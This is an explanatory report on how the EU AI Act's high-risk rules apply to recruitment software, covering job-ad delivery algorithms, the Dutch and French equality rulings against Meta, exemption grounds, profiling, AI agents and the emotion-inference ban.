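| Banner for a hospital vacancy on a nursing website | Outside point 4(a) | The advertising network also uses visitors' browsing history |
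| Campaign about a company's culture and benefits | Outside point 4(a) | The campaign in practice promotes open vacancies |
| Lorry-driver vacancy shown only to holders of the licence | Probably outside | The platform shows it only to the licence holders most likely to click |

The social-media campaign closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, in which a system collects data on users' browsing and characteristics and then prioritises an audience according to the advertiser's criteria. The Commission distinguishes that system from one that merely matches requirements such as a professional accreditation or a location. But location can also be a proxy for income or origin, because people of similar income or origin often live in the same neighbourhoods. An employer that advertises only within five kilometres of a shop may have a good reason, such as early shifts, but may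 also leave out most of a city's minority residents.

The nursing banner will mostly reach women if most of the site's readers are women. The Commission accepts this kind of skew because the site excludes nobody. That reasoning is convincing for a specialist site whose readers have the right training, but less so if an employer advertises an ordinary office job only on a site for young men's hobbies. That choice could break equality law even though it involves no high-risk system.

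### Writing advertisements and recommending jobs

The Commission treats software that helps write advertisements more leniently than software that places them. A tool that only flags discriminatory wording falls outside point 4(a). A tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description may fall within it but qualifies for the exemption, because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool itself sets the required qualifications, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, since those requirements can determine who gets the job.

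Whether a system that recommends vacancies is high-risk depends on who controls it. The Commission does not class a tool as high-risk if a jobseeker uses it to rank vacancies for her own benefit, because the employer has no control over it. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. A commercial job board lies between the two, because the jobseeker starts the search but employers may pay for a higher position in the results. The more the order depends on payment and on the board's predictions about the user, the more the results resemble targeted advertising.

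### How a platform changes the audience

An advertiser on a social network writes the text, sets a budget and defines an audience, which can be as broad as all adults in the Netherlands. The budget rarely covers everyone in that audience, so the platform's delivery algorithm selects the individuals who see the advertisement. It runs an automated auction each time a user's screen has room for an advertisement, and it favours advertisements that it predicts the user will respond to.

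The algorithm learns from earlier behaviour to predict who will respond to an advertisement. If more men than women have clicked on advertisements for mechanics, it will predict a higher response from men and show them the next such advertisement more often. More men then click on it, which confirms the prediction. An employer who wanted to reach everyone may still end up with an almost entirely male audience.

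A ban on targeting by sex doesn't prevent this. Meta, which owns Facebook, has barred advertisers from using gender to target job advertisements in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, as CNN's Carlotta Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. But the ban applies to the advertiser's choices, and the delivery algorithm then selects who sees the advertisement.

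In the Commission's social-media example, the advertiser supplies criteria, so the example doesn't settle whether placing an advertisement is high-risk when the advertiser leaves the audience open. The draft's wording favours treating that case as high-risk, because it refers to advertisements "algorithmically tailored to reach certain groups", regardless of who decides on the tailoring. Predicting what a particular user will click on is also hard to distinguish from profiling.

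A platform could argue that recruitment is not the intended purpose of its delivery system, because the system also delivers advertisements for products such as shoes and holidays. This argument is weaker if the platform treats job advertisements differently. Meta has special rules for employment campaigns, which shows that it knows advertisers use its system to recruit and has designed part of the service around that use.

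### What the delivery experiments found

Researchers can test a delivery algorithm by buying advertisements for several jobs, setting the same target audience for each, and comparing who saw them. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook in the United States. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% White for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies.

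These figures don't rule out that the algorithm was responding to qualifications, since more men than women may have forestry experience. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs with the same requirements at employers with different proportions of men and women on their staff. One pair was driving jobs at Domino's, whose drivers were nearly all men, and at the grocery service Instacart, which had many more women. Facebook's audience for the Domino's advertisement had a larger share of men than its audience for the Instacart one, which a difference in qualifications cannot explain. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a large platform can apparently deliver job advertisements without it.

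The campaign group Global Witness then brought the method to European regulators. Between 2022 and 2023 it tested Facebook in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the test in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, paid Facebook to show them, and checked the results after about a week.

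Men made up 91% of the audience for the mechanic vacancies, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. Women made up 79% of the audience for the preschool vacancies. A general difference in how much men and women use Facebook cannot explain both skews, because they run in opposite directions.

Global Witness did not compare jobs with identical requirements, so its figures alone don't separate the algorithm's effect from real differences in training or interest. Facebook said in reply to an earlier UK complaint by the group that its system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. That may explain the skew, but a woman who is a qualified mechanic can still miss a vacancy because the system estimates her interest partly from what other women have clicked on.

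Evidence from real employers' advertisements suggests the same. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ads Illegally Discriminate, Female Truckers Say* (2022) reported on a complaint to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission by Real Women in Trucking, a non-profit organisation. The complaint used data from Facebook's public library of advertisements to allege that the delivery algorithm steered vacancies by age and gender. Such data reflect ordinary recruitment, but an outsider can't always tell whether the advertiser or the platform caused a skew. Test advertisements avoid that problem because the researchers choose the settings.

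### The Dutch decision on Facebook

Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, whether Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender or age. In Opinion 2025-17 of 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender.

*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning. Showing vacancies to users is a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating, even though the jobs are with other companies. The Global Witness test was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove.

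Meta failed to do so. It acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's data points, and it did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown that it fulfilled this duty.

The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor said the test had also found that some age groups saw certain advertisements more often than others. Throughout the proceedings, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Meta declined to comment to CNN on the outcome.

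The decision is not legally binding, but Dotto reported that a court would have to consider the findings if the case went further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the decision could lead to fines from the data protection authority or orders to change particular algorithms. The complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities in the Netherlands and France.

### The French decision and what followed

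The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after complaints by Global Witness and two French women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (English version quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and that this was indirect discrimination.

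The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure that job advertisements do not discriminate, and gave Meta three months to report what it had done. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the decision on 4 November. In the longer version of the story carried by NDTV, a spokesperson said that the company disagreed and was assessing its options. The three months ended in January 2026. Anadolu Agency's article of October 2026 covered both decisions but mentioned no court case following either.

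Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, but the French decision describes something close to direct discrimination. If an algorithm uses a woman's recorded gender to decide which vacancies to show her, it treats her differently because of her gender, without applying a neutral rule. The distinction matters because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination objectively, while EU law allows very few exceptions for direct discrimination. One argument for calling it indirect is that gender is only one data point among many and the algorithm learns its pattern from clicks, without any instruction to prefer men. Removing gender from the data would not settle the question, because a user's interests and browsing can reveal it.

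Neither decision applied the AI Act, but both show that equality law already covers delivery algorithms. They also show how much enforcement depends on outsiders who are willing to buy advertisements and complain. Dotto reported that Meta had modified its algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there. A Global Witness campaigner called it "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes elsewhere. The American change suggests that the obstacle to doing the same in Europe is not mainly technical.

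### Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

Suppose the supermarket chain buys a Facebook campaign for fifty checkout jobs. If the delivery system is high-risk, Meta is clearly its provider. It is less clear whether the chain is a deployer. The chain chose to recruit with this system, wrote the advertisement and set the budget, much as it would if it used CV-ranking software hosted by the vendor. If a media agency manages the campaign, there is a similar case for treating the agency as a deployer.

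On the other reading, the chain merely buys advertising space. It has no authority over the delivery algorithm, never sees the predictions and cannot correct them. Meta operates the system and decides on every placement, so Meta would be both provider and deployer. In its example of a social-media campaign, the European Commission mentions the advertiser's criteria but doesn't say who is the provider and who is the deployer.

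The second reading is more convincing for delivery. An employer can hardly supervise how a platform selects people if it can't see the process, and the Dutch decision put the duty to monitor on Meta. The case for treating the employer as a deployer is stronger when it supplies its own targeting criteria, because it then shapes the audience. A single campaign can involve both the employer's targeting and the platform's delivery, and the final guidelines would be most useful if they specified who is responsible for each.

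Platforms also have an argument based on timing. Facebook's delivery system was on the market long before December 2027, so Meta could rely on the rule for older systems until the design changes significantly. The Commission's AI Office, which has its own powers over AI in very large platforms, may have to decide when that has happened.

An employer can reduce the problem whether or not placing the advertisement counts as high-risk. *Recruiter of computer*, a factsheet for employers from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that the algorithms of job and candidate platforms can exclude people unintentionally. It advises employers to publish vacancies through several channels. This doesn't correct a skewed campaign on Facebook, but it gives people the algorithm passed over another chance to find the job.

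### Does the branding exclusion leave a gap?

Under the Commission's generous example of employer branding, a system can fall outside point 4(a) even if it uses engagement rates or general demographics to direct advertisements about workplace culture, benefits or career development to "more suitable audiences". The advertisements must be non-discriminatory and unconnected to any specific opening.

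This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that recruitment starts with attracting potential applicants, which is the purpose of employer branding. It also rests on the assumption that the advertisements don't discriminate. Testing that assumption would require checking who saw them, but once the system is outside the high-risk class, the Act's high-risk rules no longer require its provider to do so.

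There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion. Without it, the high-risk rules could cover much ordinary corporate advertising. A person who misses a film about a company's culture can still find its vacancies, and the harm is smaller and harder to trace than when someone misses a job advertisement.

The case for excluding an advertisement is weakest when the employer hires all the time. A supermarket chain, for example, may need checkout staff all year. If its "join our team" film has a button leading to its open positions, the film works as a job advertisement even though it names no job. The draft excludes only advertisements that "do not in practice relate to a vacancy", so an authority could treat the film as a job advertisement whatever the chain calls it. The Commission could make this clearer in the final text by treating an advertisement as recruitment whenever it leads the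 viewer directly to open positions.

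## When is filtering applications or evaluating candidates high-risk?

The other two activities in point 4(a) are analysing and filtering job applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads both phrases broadly in its draft guidelines. Software can come under the first even if it only analyses or only filters applications. The second covers any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, whether given as a score, a ranking, a prediction or a written judgement.

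Whether recruitment software is high-risk depends on how it affects an applicant's chances. A tool that converts CVs to another file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, describes an application without judging it. Suitability scores do judge applications, as do profiles of candidates' competences if recruiters use them to draw up the shortlist. The Commission considers analysis that influences who reaches the next stage to be filtering. An evaluation can be high-risk without deciding who gets the job, as long as it "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by putting some applicants at the top of the list.

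The Commission's examples include more than CV screening. One system uses cameras and sensors to test whether would-be pilots see and react well enough to fly passengers. Another searches social media, job boards and a recruitment agency's own files for people who match a recruiter's criteria, so it filters people who have not applied.

Software that only displays a candidate's unaltered employment history may fall outside point 4(a). Software that reformats or sorts applications without judging them falls inside it, but may qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The two can be hard to tell apart, but the difference matters because providers must document and register exempt systems, but not systems outside point 4(a).

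Summaries will probably cause the most disputes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, asked in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) for an objective threshold that would exclude standard summarisation tools. But if a recruiter with 400 applications reads only three-line summaries, leaving out a candidate's main qualification harms the candidate as much as a low score would. A provider that sells summaries as a replacement for reading CVs would struggle to argue that they don't influence the shortlist.

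### Freelancers and other self-employed people

The Commission relies on the heading of point 4 of Annex III, "Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment", to include freelancers, independent professionals and platform workers. They may never go through recruitment in the strict sense, but clients still select them, and point 4(a) covers selection as well as recruitment. The supermarket chain's tool for ranking applicants for checkout jobs would therefore also be high-risk if the chain used it to choose freelance photographers.

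A tool that compares companies' bids for a contract falls outside point 4(a), even if one bidder is a sole trader, provided that it evaluates the bid itself. It is covered if it in effect selects or excludes the person. This distinction will be hard to apply to a photographer whose bid consists largely of her portfolio and past clients.

BSA objects that software for contracting with freelancers should not automatically count as high-risk. The objection is strongest against the Commission's example of a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, since a consumer who wants a shelf put up is hardly recruiting. The Commission reasons that the ranking determines which providers get future assignments and can therefore affect their livelihoods. That argument is convincing for someone who gets most of their work through one platform, but less so for a plumber who has plenty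 of other work.

### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

The supermarket chain's tool is high-risk even though it only gives scores to recruiters, who decide whom to interview. According to the Commission, the only test under Article 6(2) is whether the intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. Article 14 also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if adding a reviewer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could avoid all the requirements for that class by providing human oversight.

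Human involvement matters only at the exemption stage, where it can help show how small the software's task is. If recruiters read every CV in full and the software only sorts the CVs into folders by vacancy, their reading supports the claim that the software performs a narrow task. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) concludes that, for employers, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

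Business groups want human review to carry more weight in classification. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in its *Statement* on the draft (2026) that classification should consider a system's autonomy, and that tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk. BSA wanted the Commission to confirm that a tool has no material influence if a person must substantively interpret its output.

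The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil liberties group, made the opposite complaint, arguing that some of the Commission's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. It also wanted the guidelines to put more emphasis on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, summarises the submission in *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

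The experiments on oversight, in which participants mostly followed biased recommendations, support CDT Europe's position. DIHK could reply that those participants did not exercise *meaningful* oversight. But the provider has to classify the system before selling it, when it can't know how much time a particular employer's recruiters will have for each CV.

### The four grounds for exemption

A listed system must meet at least one of four conditions to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption may be narrower than many providers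 expect.

Ground (a) covers narrow procedural tasks. One hiring example is a tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", leaving staff to follow up any problem. Software that sends applicants personalised acknowledgements also qualifies. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the Commission considers that a value judgement. BSA would exempt such labels when a recruiter has set the criteria, for example when software determines whether applicants have the required experience and a recruiter then reviews the result.

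Ground (b) covers improvements to a human activity that is already complete. The Commission gives no hiring example, but its general examples include software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. Suppose a recruiter has interviewed several candidates and written up the results. A tool that flags a candidate scored 4 in her notes but 2 in her table would qualify, whereas one that proposed its own score would not. The Commission adds that the improvement should not change the position of the people affected. Read literally, this would exclude the error check whenever it helped a candidate get another interview. A more sensible reading is that the software must not make the change itself, so the recruiter remains free to correct her own mistake.

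Under ground (c), software may detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. The Commission's hiring example is an audit tool that searches anonymised CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes for signs of bias. The human assessments must already be complete, the tool may only compare them with earlier ones, and any change to a decision requires proper human review. Within these limits, the tool may have more influence than under the other grounds, because its findings can lead a recruiter to reconsider a rejection.

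Ground (d) covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching or linking files before an assessment begins, but not recommendations about a particular person. A tool that finds the company's hiring policy and the relevant employment law for a recruiter would qualify, because it supplies general information without evaluating any candidate.

The Commission also exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. It calls this a narrow procedural task, which is ground (a), but cites ground (d). The Commission's website contains the same mismatch. The system is exempt on either ground, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission accepts that both may apply to a procedural task that comes before the assessment. But a provider must record which ground it relies on, so the final text should correct the reference or cite both.

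A small change to the CV database could turn it from an exempt system into a high-risk one. If a recruiter types "forklift licence" and gets every CV containing those words, the system only searches, but if it lists the most promising candidates first, it ranks people, much like the agency's sourcing tool that the Commission classifies as high-risk. Most modern search software sorts results by relevance, so a provider would have to explain what "relevance" means in its product.

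CDT Europe wants the guidelines to state that a system which materially influences decisions can never be exempt, even if it seems to meet one of the grounds for exemption. The Commission's position is less clear, because it writes both that no separate risk assessment is necessary once a ground applies and that the grounds must be read in light of the rule on material influence. CDT Europe's proposal would prevent providers from exploiting a loosely worded ground. Taken literally, though, it could also deny the exemption under ground (c) to an audit tool whose findings lead an employer to reconsider rejected candidates.

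### Can a scoring tool avoid the rule on profiling?

As with targeted advertising, a system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption, whichever ground for exemption it meets. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission divides into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability, behaviour or interests.

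A tool that scores named applicants for suitability clearly meets all three parts of the definition. If its provider replaced the names with numbers to avoid the definition, the data would still be personal in the employer's hands, because an employer that wants to interview applicant 214 must be able to find out who that is.

The provider might instead describe the scoring as classification. The Commission accepts that sorting people by characteristics such as age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, and says it depends on the purpose. Checking whether an applicant holds a forklift licence only establishes a fact, whereas labelling her a "high fit" predicts how well she would do the job. BSA's example of required experience falls between the two. Software can calculate five years in a warehouse from the dates on a CV, but deciding whether three years in a busy stockroom are equivalent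 requires a judgement.

Scoring an applicant's test answers can still count as profiling, even though the score strictly describes the answers and not the applicant. If she scores 14 out of 20 on an arithmetic test, the employer uses that score to judge whether she can do the arithmetic the job requires, and the Commission's description of profiling includes inferences about someone's ability to perform a task. A better argument for keeping a simple test out of the high-risk category is that software which compares answers with a fixed key may not be an AI system at all.

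So a tool that gives identifiable candidates an evaluative score can't realistically avoid the profiling rule. It would also fail the four grounds, since a score is neither procedural nor preparatory. This may explain why the Commission usually relies on material influence in its examples of ranking and scoring tools, and names profiling as the reason only for a background checker. But profiling would be the simpler argument for a ranking tool, because nobody has to measure influence.

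The profiling rule matters most for tools that would otherwise be exempt, and it protects recruiters as well as applicants. The Commission describes a system that detects departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. Ground (c) might have covered the first function, but the system can't be exempt because it profiles the interviewers. A tool that identifies which managers keep rejecting women may therefore be high-risk, while one that reports only the overall pattern can stay exempt.

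### Documenting and registering an exemption

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission says the document should give the system's intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, the ground for exemption, and why it does not profile people. The provider must give the document to a market surveillance authority on request. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy a tool that its seller calls exempt.

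The Commission wanted the AI Omnibus to reduce the registration burden on these providers, as explained in its proposal, available on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments. But the legislators kept the duty in Article 6(4). The amendments to Article 6 only add paragraphs about product safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, reproduces them in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

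The AI Omnibus simplified the paperwork for high-risk systems. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must create. Their quality management requirements must also be proportionate to their size. These changes slightly weaken the incentive to claim an exemption, although an exempt provider still avoids far more work than it takes on.

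Authorities can re-examine an exemption and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules, authorities can also fine it. BSA asked for a transition period during which good-faith mistakes would not count as circumvention, and DIHK wanted sanctions reserved for deliberate misrepresentation. The Act's wording already partly meets these requests, because "circumvent" suggests intent. But authorities will have to infer that intent from documents, so a thin assessment is risky.

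### Linked modules and AI agents

The Commission would assess several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This is meant to prevent providers from dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless separately, such as one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the vacancy, and a third that arranges the results. A module that would be exempt on its own keeps the exemption in such a system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the output that influences the decision.

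The same approach applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. An agent might open the supermarket chain's recruitment inbox, extract data from the CVs, obtain scores for them, book interviews with the top ten applicants and reject everyone else. Booking an interview is a routine task, but here the agent books only for the people it has selected.

DIHK fears that this approach will catch agents that merely transfer information or coordinate documents while people make the decisions. Under the Commission's main explanation, in paragraph 75, these agents should not be high-risk, because the linked actions must together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 is worded more loosely. It denies the exemption to a module that forms part of a system which materially influences decisions, "or" part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI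 systems". Read literally, the second alternative would make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because an agent operates it. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and could fix it by repeating the condition from paragraph 75.

BSA raises a different problem, that the developer of a component could be treated as the developer of the whole high-risk system. Suppose an employer connects one company's CV parser, which extracts data from CVs, to another company's ranking software. The parser's developer may not know about it. Article 25(4) of the Act treats the two roles as separate, since it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The sensible result is to classify the combination as high-risk and hold the company that assembled it responsible. The Commission should say so, because its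 draft focuses on how to classify the combined system and leaves open who is responsible for it.

### A product suite, part by part

Suppose the software firm now sells the supermarket chain a complete hiring suite. The table classifies each part as if the chain had bought it separately.

| Part | What it does | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Copies dates, jobs and qualifications into a database | Exempt under (a) or (d) | Its data feed the ranker |
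| Job-description writer | Turns a recruiter's list of tasks and requirements into text | Exempt under (a) | It sets the requirements itself |
| CV ranker | Scores applicants against the job description | High-risk | Removing the scores and the ranking |
| Interview scheduler | Finds times that suit both sides and sends reminders | Exempt under (a) | It decides who gets an interview |
| Answer scorer | Marks applicants' written or spoken answers | High-risk | It infers emotions from faces or voices, which is banned |
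| Background checker | Labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk" | High-risk | It only confirms a credential in an official register |
| Audit tool | Looks for bias in anonymised past decisions | Exempt under (c) | It comments on live cases or evaluates individual recruiters |

The parser is unlikely to keep its exemption inside the suite. If it misreads a foreign date format and records eight years of experience as one, the ranker will score the applicant lower even though it is working correctly, so testing the ranker alone would not find the fault. The job-description writer may also lose its exemption, because the Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it both writes a description and evaluates CVs against it.

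The case for treating the scheduler as separate is stronger, because it starts work after the recruiter has decided whom to invite. The exempt scheduler in the Commission's example also lets candidates request a sign language interpreter or extra time, which may reveal a disability. If the suite passed such a request to the answer scorer, the scheduler would supply information to a system that evaluates candidates and would no longer handle only logistics.

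A system that scores applicants' answers clearly evaluates candidates, whether they type or speak. The Commission mentions systems that question applicants through an animated figure on the screen and process the video and audio. These systems score the answers and generate a ranking that determines who gets an interview.

The background checker draws on employment records, social media and, where the law permits, financial data. It may flag things such as employment gaps or controversial posts online. BSA objects that classifying it as high-risk would discourage checks that serve security. The objection is reasonable for a check of a security guard's criminal record, where the law allows an employer to see it, but not for a "medium risk" label based partly on a career break. An employer that only needs to confirm a licence can use a tool that does only that. The checker still falls under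 point 4(a) when it is used after a provisional offer, because the Commission counts checks on provisionally hired workers as recruitment if the result may affect their access to work.

The audit tool can stay exempt if it remains separate from the live system. If the firm sent the tool's findings straight back to the ranker to adjust its scores, the two would begin to operate as one system. Anonymity may be the hardest condition to meet. Interview notes often mention a former employer, an accent or a family situation, and a colleague could recognise the applicant from these details even without a name.

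### Tools that only the candidate uses

Very similar software can fall outside point 4(a) when applicants use it. According to the Commission, a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a job description and suggests changes to improve her chances is not high-risk. It may compare the two in exactly the same way as an employer's ranking tool. But the candidate controls the process and only she sees the recommendations, as with a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker.

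The Commission acknowledges that tools that advise applicants may indirectly affect who gets the job. The finding that some models favour CVs they generated suggests that the effect can be large. Excluding these tools from the high-risk category still makes sense, because an applicant can ignore advice she dislikes but not the employer's ranking.

A tool on the employer's own careers page would be a harder case. The supermarket chain might invite visitors to upload a CV and find out whether they are a "good match" before they apply. Even if only the visitor sees the result, a discouraging answer may stop a qualified person from applying. Because the employer chose and configured the tool, it fails the Commission's condition that it operate outside the potential employer's control.

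### When a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank CVs

Instead of using specialised software, a recruiter might upload fifty CVs to a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best five. The chatbot would then be filtering applications and evaluating candidates, just as the supermarket chain's ranker does. But high-risk status depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the chatbot's provider may never have intended it for hiring.

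Under the Commission's broad reading of intended purpose, the chatbot itself would be high-risk if its maker promoted it for every kind of office work without consistently excluding hiring. If the maker clearly rules out recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk when it enters the market.

The recruiter's own act is then decisive, because if she changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, her employer would take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1). BSA argues that a customer who puts such a system to *any* high-risk use changes its intended purpose in this way, and that the Commission's reading effectively abolishes the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants clear examples of contract terms that are enough to exclude high-risk uses.

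It is doubtful whether one prompt changes a system's intended purpose. An employer has plainly built a recruitment tool if it writes standing instructions for ranking CVs, connects a chatbot to its applicant database and tells its recruiters to use it. This is less clear if a single recruiter asks the chatbot to rank CVs once, against company policy. If her prompt doesn't change the intended purpose and the chatbot's maker has excluded hiring, nobody has a provider's duties for that ranking.

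CDT Europe wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities. The Commission plans separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. Until then, BSA's position has a practical weakness, because it would assign responsibility to the party that knows least about the model. Normally the original provider must help the new one, and the amended Article 25(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, now lists documentation, technical access and information about known faults. But the AI Omnibus kept the original Act's exception to this duty, which applies if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The employer could then have to prove that a chatbot meets the Act's requirements without any right to the information it needs.

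This arrangement is fair to a maker that genuinely tried to keep its product out of hiring, but it also gives every maker a reason to add the exclusion. The safest option for employers is not to use general chatbots to evaluate candidates unless the maker expressly supports that use and accepts the role of provider.

### The boundary with the ban on inferring emotions

Some evaluation tools are illegal rather than high-risk. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the high-risk rules, this prohibition has applied since February 2025. The Commission explains that if a system falls under both the prohibition and point 4(a), the prohibition prevails, and testing or oversight cannot make the system lawful.

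In its separate guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include candidates in a selection procedure, even though they don't yet work for the employer. This fits the purpose of the ban, since applicants are in no better position than employees to refuse.

The boundary then depends on whether the data is biometric, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission treats inferences from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm as based on biometric data, but not inferences from the content of a typed text. The answer scorer may therefore assess whether an applicant's explanation of a safety rule is correct, which is a high-risk use, but it may not judge her enthusiasm from her tone of voice.

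A tool that transcribes a spoken answer and judges the mood of the transcript falls between these two. If it discards the recording and analyses only the words, it seems to fall outside the ban, although it would still be high-risk and would probably tell the employer little about the applicant's ability. BSA wants labels such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative" not to count as emotions. That would change little for text, but it would open a large gap in the ban for voices and faces, because a vendor could rename its enthusiasm score a positivity score and carry on as before.

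### Is the draft too broad or too narrow?

Business groups complained during the consultation that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could classify too many systems as high-risk, according to MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. BSA called the approach to recruitment "overbroad and impractical" and wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems that directly support the selection, screening or assessment of individual candidates. There is little dispute about candidate ranking, which is central to most hiring software. Even the DIHK accepts that it may be high-risk, along with CV screening, profile matching and automated pre-selection.

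BSA's more specific complaint about sourcing tools is that an employer that searches a professional network with AI might have to tell everyone on the platform that it used the tool and didn't pick them. That would be absurd, so the duty to inform people should be interpreted sensibly. But the tool should still be regulated, because people whom the search overlooks may never hear of the job.

DIHK also suggested lighter treatment for smaller companies, based on their size and the number of people affected. The number of people affected is a reasonable measure of potential harm, but company size is a poor one because a vendor with twelve employees can sell a ranking tool to hundreds of employers.

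On the trade union side, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, warned against narrowing the high-risk class. They wrote about machinery rather than recruitment, after the AI Omnibus moved AI safety rules for machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk regime. They argued that responsibility should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy a technology, not with workers. This argument could also support a broad reading of point 4(a), since an applicant has even less influence over the software than an employee does.

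CDT Europe argued that several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, mainly in education, welfare and migration. It opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on linear or logistic regression, older statistical methods that calculate a result from a weighted sum of characteristics. CDT Europe was concerned with credit, insurance and welfare decisions, but its objection could also matter for hiring because a CV ranker can use the same methods. If the Commission excluded them, a provider could replace a complex model with a simple formula trained on the same past decisions, reject largely the same applicants and avoid high-risk classification.

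## What must the maker of a hiring system do about bias?

If the CV-ranking tool is high-risk, the software firm that makes it must look for bias while building it, test it before the first sale and monitor it afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of these duties, which come from several articles of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* compares the old and new text and shows that the AI Omnibus moved the rule on sensitive data out of that article but left its duties on bias and data quality unchanged.

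### Examining the data

Developers usually fit a model to training data, tune it with validation data, and run a final independent check with testing data. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine these three datasets for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The provider must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it has identified (Article 10(2)(g)).

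Suppose the firm trains its ranker on ten years of the supermarket chain's hiring decisions. It might find that recruiters rarely interviewed people with a gap in employment, most of whom were women. The firm could stop the ranker from using employment gaps, or train it to predict something other than past interviews. The Act lets the firm choose the remedy and doesn't require it to remove all of the bias.

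The duty to mitigate covers only biases that the firm has identified, so a firm that examines its data superficially will have little to correct. An authority would then have to show that the examination was inadequate, which is harder than showing that the firm ignored a bias it had found.

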